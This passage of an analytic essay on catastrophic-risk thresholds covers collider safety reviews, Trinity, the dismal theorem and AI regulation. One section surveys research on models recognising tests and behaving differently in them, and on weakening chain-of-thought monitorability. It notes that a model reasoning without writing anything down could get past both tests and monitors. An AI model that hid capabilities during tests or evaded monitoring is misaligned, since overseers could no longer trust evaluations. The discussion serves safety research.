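Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory was incomplete, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

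The best data Ord and colleagues found on slips in simple arithmetic came from hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of drug administrations. They doubt that risk analysts are many orders of magnitude better, though analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic. They suggest a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, largely of rounding and transcription.

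These rates are only loosely relevant to a safety argument. Most rounding errors don't turn a safe conclusion into a dangerous one, and a retracted biology paper is very different from a safety review that several teams have checked. Counting trivial flaws raises P(not A), but it should also lower P(X | not A), because trivial flaws don't change the conclusion. Only the product of the two matters, and no data give it directly. Still, the evidence makes one in a thousand a reasonable starting point for the chance of error, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims one in a million.

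Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also applies to their own paper, *Probing the Improbable*. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

### Would this forbid dropping a pencil?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. If the mere possibility of error is enough to stop an AI system when R is high, it might seem enough to stop everything else too.

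Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The two expected losses cancel, and the decision depends on ordinary considerations. They add that their method uses only a weak form of decision theory, so if it did lead to absurd conclusions, the fault would lie in decision theory itself.

This answer works well for pencils, but only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. If R has no upper limit, the slightest imbalance is enough to decide the matter. People who have no idea which way the imbalance goes can reasonably treat it as zero, but that is a judgement about their ignorance that doesn't follow from the formula.

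The argument that equally obscure risks cancel out is less help with advanced AI. Researchers have described ways in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe, so the risk of allowing one is not automatically cancelled by an obscure risk of stopping it. Stopping it may well carry catastrophic risks too, but someone has to argue for those and estimate them.

### What independent arguments can repair

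Some chance of error always remains, but a second argument for safety can reduce it. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists used several lines of argument this way when they assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider.

The number of independent safety arguments needed, like the number of tests, grows with the logarithm of R. Suppose that any one sound argument would rule out catastrophe, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, independently of the others. With a base rate of 1%, two arguments are enough at R = 1 million, three at a billion and four at a trillion. But a fourth argument is much harder to find than a fourth test, because it has to depend on different assumptions from the other three. If there is even a one in 10,000 chance that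 some mistake undermines all of them, the regulator again can't get the probability of catastrophe below about one in a million.

Different checks also catch different mistakes. A second team that repeats the calculations can find arithmetic errors, but if it uses the same model, it will repeat any mistake in the model. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend using separate theories and models as well as repeating the calculations. They also suggest having one team try to show danger and an opposing team try to assess the risk objectively, because people who hope for a particular answer tend to find it.

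Adding parts to a single argument lowers confidence in its conclusion if every part has to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The part they examined was meant to show that an AI system could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, and a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. By the same arithmetic, reducing the total doubt to 1 in 100,000 would mean doubting each component by no more than about 1 in 700,000.

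Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very hard to reach where a component depends on judgements about the future. They leave open whether practical methods could give the confidence that catastrophic harms require, but say that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help. They propose having language models play the part of an expert panel to make the estimates reproducible. That could make the reasoning easier to inspect, but experts played by similar models may make similar mistakes.

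### What current AI evidence can establish

Other industries set thresholds as low as these. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists American guidance that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. National targets for a large release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million per year. So a p* of one in eight million is not absurd in itself. But aircraft makers can check their estimates against a long record of flights and minor failures, and nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic AI. Zamalloa-Chion wants AI developers to be far more cautious, but doesn't want them to produce clever arguments that the risk of doom is one in ten billion.

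AI companies accept that they are far from meeting this standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is challenging, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on industries that have used safety cases for decades to criticise how AI developers have approached them so far.

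Most of the evidence in these cases comes from tests, and a model might pass many of them for the same reason, that it can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave leading models records of test sessions and of real use and asked which was which. The models did well above chance, and within each company's family the newest did best. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. They also found that six openly available models distinguished tests from ordinary use internally but rarely mentioned it, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized a test.

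A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests, and they note that a model might behave worse in a test if it thinks its actions there have no consequences, which would produce false alarms. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway.

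That last finding is quite reassuring for a regulator with R = 99, but it hardly helps at R = 1 million. A small average effect is compatible with one dangerous system in a thousand hiding what it can do, and the limit at that R is about one in 10,000. To establish a rate that low by direct trial with 95% confidence, testers would need to test about 30,000 dangerous systems and catch every one.

As with the memory errors, it may be more productive to address the cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. If that worked reliably on models that had developed this behaviour on their own, it could lower the chance of a shared failure in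 a way that more tests cannot. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators may not have.

Monitoring a system in use could provide a second argument that it is safe, since a monitor might catch a danger that the tests missed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes the ability to monitor models as central to the company's safety cases. Part of that monitoring relies on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI's results indicate that this will get harder as models become more capable, though the measures are imperfect.

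The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has found signs of the same trend. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, describes three jobs for oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, drawing on the institute's own testing, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. They add that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

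This evidence makes it hard to treat tests and monitoring as independent, though it doesn't give the probability that both fail. If evaluators and monitors both rely on a model's written reasoning, a model that can reason without writing anything down could get past both. The regulator then couldn't estimate that probability by simply multiplying the two failure rates.

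## How did physicists judge the risk that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the physics laboratory CERN collides protons and atomic nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Before it started in 2008, critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. A false alarm would have delayed an expensive experiment, while a missed catastrophe would have killed everyone, so R was enormous by almost any estimate. CERN still went ahead, for reasons that physicists had largely worked out nine years earlier for a smaller collider in the United States.

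### The Brookhaven reviews

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The physicist Frank Wilczek, answering a letter about black holes in *Scientific American*, raised another hypothetical danger, strangelets, and said that a disaster was "not plausible". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, describes the surge of press enquiries that followed. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the disaster scenarios. By the end of September, they had reported that there was no reason to delay.

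A strangelet would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract a nucleus, absorb it and keep growing until the whole Earth became a dense ball about 100 metres in radius. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for this: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps must last long enough to do harm, its most stable form must be negatively charged, and the collider must be able to make it. They thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason why either of the last two should hold.

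Physicists also had observational evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. One fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and the collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Jaffe and colleagues therefore put the chance of such a disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For strangelets, they pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies equal to or higher than those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon.

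Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so any strangelet it made would also be moving fast and would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

They therefore looked at head-on collisions in nature, which happen when cosmic rays hit each other in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually make the stars explode. Astronomers see no more than about five stellar explosions per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how many strangelets could be causing. Dar and colleagues used this limit to calculate that one collision has less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet.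 At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is at most 2 in a billion per year.

The bound was much weaker for the LHC, which would collide heavy nuclei at about 30 times the energy. Nature produces far fewer head-on collisions at that energy, so the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 53,000. The same reasoning then rules out only risks above about 1 in 10,000 per year. Dar and colleagues said the LHC would need better limits or more reliance on theory.

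Even the Brookhaven bound had loopholes. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before it could reach a star, and Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more. Jaffe and colleagues replied that the assumptions behind these loopholes would not make a disaster more likely, and that no bound holds if one assumes arbitrarily bad physics. Both points are right, but they leave the safety case dependent on theory, and the cosmic-ray evidence was appealing because it might hold even if the theory was wrong.

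### Are these small numbers?

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that their bound of 2 in a billion per year, multiplied by 500 million years, gives 1, so it is compatible with the collider very probably destroying the Earth in that time. Kent also multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive, which the reviewers had not done.

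| Evidence | Highest chance of disaster it allows, over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main bound (Dar and colleagues) | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, if the destruction is slow (Dar and colleagues) | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions (Jaffe and colleagues) | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

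In the first version of their Brookhaven review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a bound as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they tightened their calculations tenfold and removed the phrase. They added that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. As Kent understands it, the US government had approved the experiment based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get new approval.

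Kent thinks the experiment would clearly not have been allowed if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, whatever its scientific value. Multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the world's population gives the expected number of deaths. If a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as that number of certain deaths, the main bound is not reassuring by itself. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd", but anyone who rejects it needs some other way to compare a tiny chance of an enormous loss with a delay.

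Kent also compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, under which the risk of killing about five people must not exceed one in a million per year. Scaled up to the death of everyone on Earth, that limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. It falls to 10⁻²² if future generations are counted too, assuming a population of ten billion for the next billion years.

These limits are harder to defend than the 120-death test. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ for a single year of running implies an R of 10¹⁵, which means that losing a year of the collider is about as bad as six millionths of a death. Kent concedes that such a limit might turn out to be too strict if the benefits were weighed. The 120-death test avoids this problem because people can consider the benefits when they answer it.

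All the figures in the table are upper limits. Kent stresses that the true risk might be far lower, and would be zero if current theory is correct. The evidence for the limits is also weaker than it looks. In a note added in 2015, he calculated that if the danger were as large as the Moon-based bounds allow, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a danger of that size, with a likelihood ratio of 0.37. It is much stronger evidence against a danger ten times larger, for which the ratio would be about 1 in 22,000.

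### Black holes become possible

In 1999, physicists had also said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts that in 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make black holes if space has extra dimensions, because gravity could then be much stronger at very short distances. One prediction was up to one black hole per second. Nobody knows whether the extra dimensions exist, so the physicists' 1999 assurance may still be correct, but they gave it with too much confidence. Ord and colleagues would call this a failure of theory, like Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth.

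A panel commissioned by CERN reported in 2003 that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had predicted this radiation about thirty years earlier, and nearly all physicists accept it, but nobody had observed it. In 2004, one of the pioneers of the theory publicly questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raised another problem, which is that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if most planets were destroyed quickly, observers on the remaining ones would look back on a long, safe history. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The survival of other planets and old stars is better evidence, because we could have lived to see them destroyed.

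That doesn't help with the decay of empty space, which would reach us at the same moment as any sign of it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before disaster reached their region. The Earth's late formation implies, with 99.9% confidence, that a region of space lasts more than about a billion years on average. They relied on the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions would set off a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, which limits the collider's risk to one in a trillion per year.

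Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the method fails for most kinds of catastrophe. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, so a high rate of asteroid strikes would not favour early planets. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in a revised version of their paper, where they need the argument only for the decay of empty space, which would wipe out a region whether or not it had planets. Kent also objected that the factor of 1,000 drops to 10 on the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions. He denied that one in a trillion is reassuringly small for a man-made risk to everyone.

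By then, as Ord and colleagues point out, the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety argument. The corrected figure was still tiny, so the conclusion held, but experts had examined the argument closely and missed the flaw.

### The LHC and its natural predecessors

CERN's main safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), first compared the number of collisions planned for the LHC with the number cosmic rays had already produced. The LHC's two largest detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over the life of the experiments. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and a billion times on the Sun. Across the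 visible universe, they have done so about 10³¹ times, and they do so about 3 × 10¹³ more times every second.

The larger counts matter because, even without the selection problem, 100,000 safe runs would rule out only a risk above about 3 in 100,000 per run, with 95% confidence. In a population of 6.5 billion, a risk of that size means nearly 200,000 expected deaths per run. The rest of the reassurance comes from the stars, provided that what happens to them is a good guide to what would happen on Earth.

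For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues relied mostly on results from Brookhaven. The particles produced in collisions there closely matched a model that treats the collisions as a furnace at over a trillion degrees. A strangelet is about as fragile as an ordinary nucleus, so making one would be about as likely as making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC should be even less likely to make one, because its collisions would be at least as hot and the raw material would be less concentrated. They added that the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial check of the furnace model.

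### Three layers against black holes

The gap that Dar and colleagues found for strangelets also exists for black holes. A cosmic ray would create a black hole moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while the LHC might create one slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008) dealt with this in three steps in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*.

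Physicists first argued that a microscopic black hole would not last. They cited Hawking radiation and the general quantum-mechanical principle that an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it. Ordinary particles could carry away every conserved property of a black hole made from colliding quarks, so it should decay in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

If black holes did last, most of them would start with an electric charge, because quarks are charged. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made. Billions would have built up inside both, with no visible effect. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be stable and lose its charge. But the process that would remove the charge depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so it is hard to see how a black hole could lose its charge without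 evaporating.

Finally, they considered the case in which black holes were both stable and neutral. A black hole's growth rate would depend on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the remaining life of the solar system to do noticeable harm. If it is greater, the black hole might grow much faster. According to Johnson, their analysis allowed for the Earth's destruction in as little as 300,000 years if there is only one extra dimension.

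Here the evidence comes from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. Cosmic rays would have created such black holes in them, and if the critical distance were more than about 1.5 nanometres, the black holes would have destroyed stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Every possible distance is therefore covered by at least one of the two arguments, and those between 1.5 and 20 nanometres are covered by both. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. The evidence from stars also avoids the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found, because the destruction of a white dwarf would not kill the people observing it.

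The first two steps also back each other up. If the quantum principles behind Hawking radiation are wrong, black holes might not decay, but they would probably keep their charge, and the Earth's history would then show that they are harmless.

### Plaga's challenge

Shortly before the LHC started, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga described a danger that he thought earlier safety arguments had missed. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), he supposed that Hawking radiation is very weak in a newly made black hole and becomes stronger as the black hole grows. The black hole might then settle at a mass of about a kilogram, taking in matter and radiating it away at 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a major thermonuclear explosion every second. That heat would be too small to notice in a white dwarf, so white dwarfs could survive even if such black holes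 were deadly on Earth.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on Claimed Risk from Metastable Black Holes*, answered that Plaga had used a formula for ordinary gravity at a scale where, on his own assumptions, it did not apply. They calculated that the black hole would give off about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than Plaga's figure. They also complained that he cited William Unruh's doubts about Hawking radiation but not Unruh's later comments in support of it.

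Plaga had a second objection, which they did not address in their reply. The white-dwarf argument assumes that black holes have at least three times a certain minimum mass, because theory makes no reliable predictions about lighter ones. Plaga suggested that lighter ones might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. He gave no positive reason to think they would, and the arguments from decay and charge don't depend on white dwarfs. Still, this leaves a gap in the third layer, which was meant to hold if those two failed. In a later version, Plaga attributed the disagreement with his critics to different starting assumptions about microscopic black holes.

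### What if the whole argument is wrong?

Ord and colleagues praised the layered structure but asked what would follow if the whole argument had a serious flaw. They supposed, for illustration, that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. The rule gives the same threshold if stopping a safe LHC is as bad as 1,000 deaths, which makes R 6.5 million.

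They then assumed only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was seriously flawed, a tenth of their usual starting point. Even so, for the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, or below 1.5 in a million if people accepted only one expected death. They thought it overly bold to assume even the 0.15% limit was met without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 review should not be the last word.

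A figure below 0.15% may be less bold than they thought, because a flaw in the argument would not by itself create a danger. Space would also need extra dimensions of the right size, and the LHC would have to make black holes that did not decay, lost their charge, moved slowly enough to stay in the Earth and grew quickly. But the reviewers never estimated the probability of all this, so their case does not settle whether such a low figure is justified.

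According to Johnson, Mangano estimated in a talk at Oxford that if dangerous black holes were possible, a particular white dwarf would have had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving. That figure, too, depends on the argument being sound.

The LHC's own construction shows how experts can miss simple mistakes. In 2007, one of its magnet units burst during a test because the designers had overlooked a "very simple balance of forces", in the words of the director of the laboratory that built it. Four engineering reviews had missed it too. The following year, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 more units. Neither accident had anything to do with black holes, but the engineers, like the physicists who assessed that risk, had strong reasons to get their work right.

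### The court cases and Johnson's proposals

Some critics went to court, but in 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed one suit, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, because the court lacked jurisdiction. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) found that no suit had yet produced a ruling on whether the LHC was safe. CERN also has legal immunity in France and Switzerland, its two host countries.

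A judge who had reached that question would have found conflicting precedents. In 1946, an American appeals court declared that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that makes R infinite. In 1997, another court weighed probabilities and costs before refusing to stop the launch of the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

Johnson proposes that judges examine the people behind a safety argument, since they can't check the physics. In 2009 he suggested looking for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias. In his 2017 chapter he added the scientists' culture and working relationships, and the number of discretionary judgements the argument requires. He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. His example is the physicist Lisa Randall,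 who dismissed the black-hole risk but warned that financial experts had conflicts of interest and ignored unlikely disasters. Randall acknowledged the tension between these positions.

CERN does poorly on these tests. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked in its theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had also co-written the paper that the black-hole section relied on. Ellis later called the conclusions of such reviews "foregone", meaning that physicists can always answer the latest worry with the cosmic-ray argument. His remark is a sign of bias, but it also gives a scientific reason for reaching the same conclusion each time. Outside reviewers would also have been hard to find, because about half the world's particle physicists use CERN.

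Johnson's tests could help a judge estimate how likely a safety argument is to be flawed, though a biased panel can still be right. The tests are much less help in estimating how likely a disaster would be if the argument were flawed, and no help in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### A risk of zero

CERN avoided the question of acceptable risk by denying any risk. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee wrote that the review amounted to proof. According to Johnson, CERN's chief science officer said that officials were instructed to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. Ellis replied "Absolutely" when a colleague praised him for avoiding the word "probability".

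This caution was reasonable, because the public can easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate, and any number above zero looks alarming when multiplied by the world's population. CERN's reviewers also did not choose a threshold or weigh the benefits. If the probability really is zero, they did not need to, because no value of R could justify a ban. But anyone who thinks the safety argument might be wrong still needs to know how much risk is too much. Kent wanted institutions to agree on acceptable limits before an experiment comes up for approval, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

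By 2015, the LHC was colliding protons at 13 trillion electronvolts, close to its design energy. The Earth's survival is only weak evidence that the decision to run it was right. Someone who thought the LHC had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth would still have expected it to run safely with 99.9% probability. Survival therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.999 between that view and the view that the LHC is harmless, so it should hardly change that person's mind. Nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction, and a black hole that took 300,000 years to grow would not have had noticeable effects yet.

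Results that test the argument's assumptions are more informative than survival alone. The Brookhaven data on how particles form made strangelets less plausible, which the lab's survival could not do. The evidence available in 2008 was strong, and the decision to run the LHC was reasonable if that evidence made the risk small enough.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers have nothing comparable to the LHC's 10³¹ natural precedents. They have released many systems without a catastrophe, but each new generation is more capable than the last, so relying on that record is like judging a new collider only by weaker ones. Cosmic rays were good evidence of the LHC's safety because many of them had more energy than anything it could produce.

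Expert opinion differs as well. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. It is one person's estimate and covers AI as a whole, not a particular system. But if a single decision carried a 10% risk, the rule would require stopping at any R above 9, with no need to argue about tiny probabilities or the value of future generations.

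In 2025, Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of their systems, as physicists had calculated the probability that Trinity, the first nuclear test, in 1945, would ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have called off the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

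This is one answer to Rudner's question about the Manhattan Project. A threshold of three in a million implies an R of about 330,000. Some 2.3 billion people were alive then, so the threshold implies that giving up the test would have been as bad as about 7,000 deaths.

The calculation itself is more doubtful. Kent found that the technical report on the danger, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, contains no probability and no way to derive one. The three physicists argue that a runaway reaction is unreasonable to expect, but they concede that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommend further work. In 2000, Kent contacted Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project. Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large.

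Trinity is therefore a precedent for stating a threshold, but not for calculating whether a project meets it. An AI company that adopted Compton's threshold of three in a million would have to include the chance that its own safety argument was wrong. With a base rate of 1%, the argument's chance of being wrong would have to be below about 1 in 3,300, so the usual starting estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be too high.

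## What happens when the possible loss has no upper limit?

The rule still works when the possible loss is very large, but it becomes strict. If R is 8 million, p* is about one in eight million, and a regulator can at least look for evidence that meets that threshold. But some writers call the loss from an AI catastrophe unlimited. This can mean that one outcome, such as extinction, is infinitely bad, or that every outcome has a finite loss but a worse outcome is always possible.

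### Why infinity is not a strict standard

Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. If extinction is infinitely bad, a system with a 1% chance of causing it has the same expected loss as one with a 50% chance or a one-in-a-trillion chance. The expected-loss rule can't rank these systems, and safety work that cuts the risk from 50% to 1% appears to achieve nothing.

If stopping a system carries no chance of extinction, stopping has a finite expected loss, so under the rule the regulator should stop every system. But if stopping has even a one in a trillion chance of leading to extinction by some other route, both options have infinite expected loss and the rule can't rank them. The regulator can't calculate R either, because R depends on the difference between two losses, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

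One repair is to choose the option with the lowest probability of extinction and consider other losses only to break ties. That does make a 1% risk preferable to a 50% risk. However, it is a different rule, and following it would mean giving up a cure for every cancer to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion trillion. Anyone using it to argue for prohibiting AI would still have to show that prohibition lowers the total chance of extinction from all causes.

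Models that describe a loss as unbounded often use a finite number for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) does this for two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The catastrophe, D, would hit both developers whoever caused it, so it appears in the payoffs from deploying first and from coming second, and cancels out when a developer compares them. Tan concludes that a larger D does not deter the race. This conclusion depends on assuming that a developer who waits faces the same chance of catastrophe anyway, and that D is finite, since an infinite D would not cancel.

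### When there is always something worse

Expected loss can grow without limit even when every possible loss is finite. Suppose there is an endless list of possible disasters, in which disaster number n has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and a loss of 2ⁿ. Each disaster adds exactly 1 to the expected loss, so a regulator who considers ten disasters gets a total of 10, and one who considers a thousand gets 1,000. If the losses were 1.5ⁿ instead, each disaster would add less than the one before, and the total would never exceed 3. The rule therefore still works for an endless list if the probabilities shrink fast enough to offset the growing losses.

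Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the difference with building near an earthquake fault. Planners who consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century might keep houses 100 metres from the fault. As they include rarer earthquakes, the best distance may hardly change, or may settle at a larger figure. But if the distance rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, there is no best distance.

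### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be a case of this kind. His "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), starts with C, which is future consumption, after subtracting all damage, as a share of today's consumption. Let y be the natural logarithm of C, so that y = 0 means no change and y = −2.3 means a 90% fall. Suppose y follows a bell curve with a known centre but an unknown spread. People have to estimate the spread from n past observations and their prior knowledge, whose strength he calls k.

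If they knew the spread, s, the probability of a fall would shrink extremely fast as the fall got larger, roughly as e^(−y²/2s²). Since they don't, they have to average over many bell curves with different spreads, and the widest of these account for most of the probability of an extreme fall. The average therefore has a "fat tail", which shrinks only as 1/|y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ.

The next ingredient is a standard utility function, which scores how well off people are at each level of consumption. In a common version the score is −1/C, so it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The value of one extra unit of consumption is then 1/C², which equals e^(2|y|) when consumption has fallen. To find its expected value, one has to add up terms of the form

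e^(2|y|) / |y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ.

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum and the expected loss are both infinite. More observations make n larger, but no finite n makes the expected loss finite. Taken literally, the result means society should sacrifice almost everything today to protect a little consumption in that future.

How seriously to take this depends on how much people know. If n + k is 50 and the past observations are close together, the terms start growing only after consumption has fallen by a factor of about 70 billion. A world that now consumes $100 trillion a year would by then be consuming about $1,400 a year in total. If n + k is only 4, the terms start growing after a fall of about 86%, which is easier to imagine. Catastrophic AI is closer to the second case, since there are no past catastrophes to learn from.

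To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which people are dead and the loss stops growing. He derives the floor from λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of death. For an individual, λ is very roughly 100 times annual consumption. For a whole civilisation it is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much. He calculates that with λ = 1,000, removing a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe would be worth 83% of consumption. His formulas also give the other figures here, if a ban removes the whole risk:

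| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk | Risk at which a ban costing 1% of consumption is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 1 in 990,000 |

With a floor, the rule again gives a definite threshold. But each tenfold rise in λ lowers the threshold by a factor of about ten, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing λ.

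### Does the theorem apply?

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepts that there are good reasons to expect fat tails but objects to a utility function that puts no limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. Zero consumption usually means death, so an extra unit would be worth a great deal to somebody near zero, but not an infinite amount. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of global warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. In his model, consumption after T degrees of warming is 1/(1 + T) of today's level, and the value of an extra unit rises as consumption falls, up to a cap. The table applies his formulas with several different caps, setting the value of an extra unit today to 1.

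| Consumption at which the value stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
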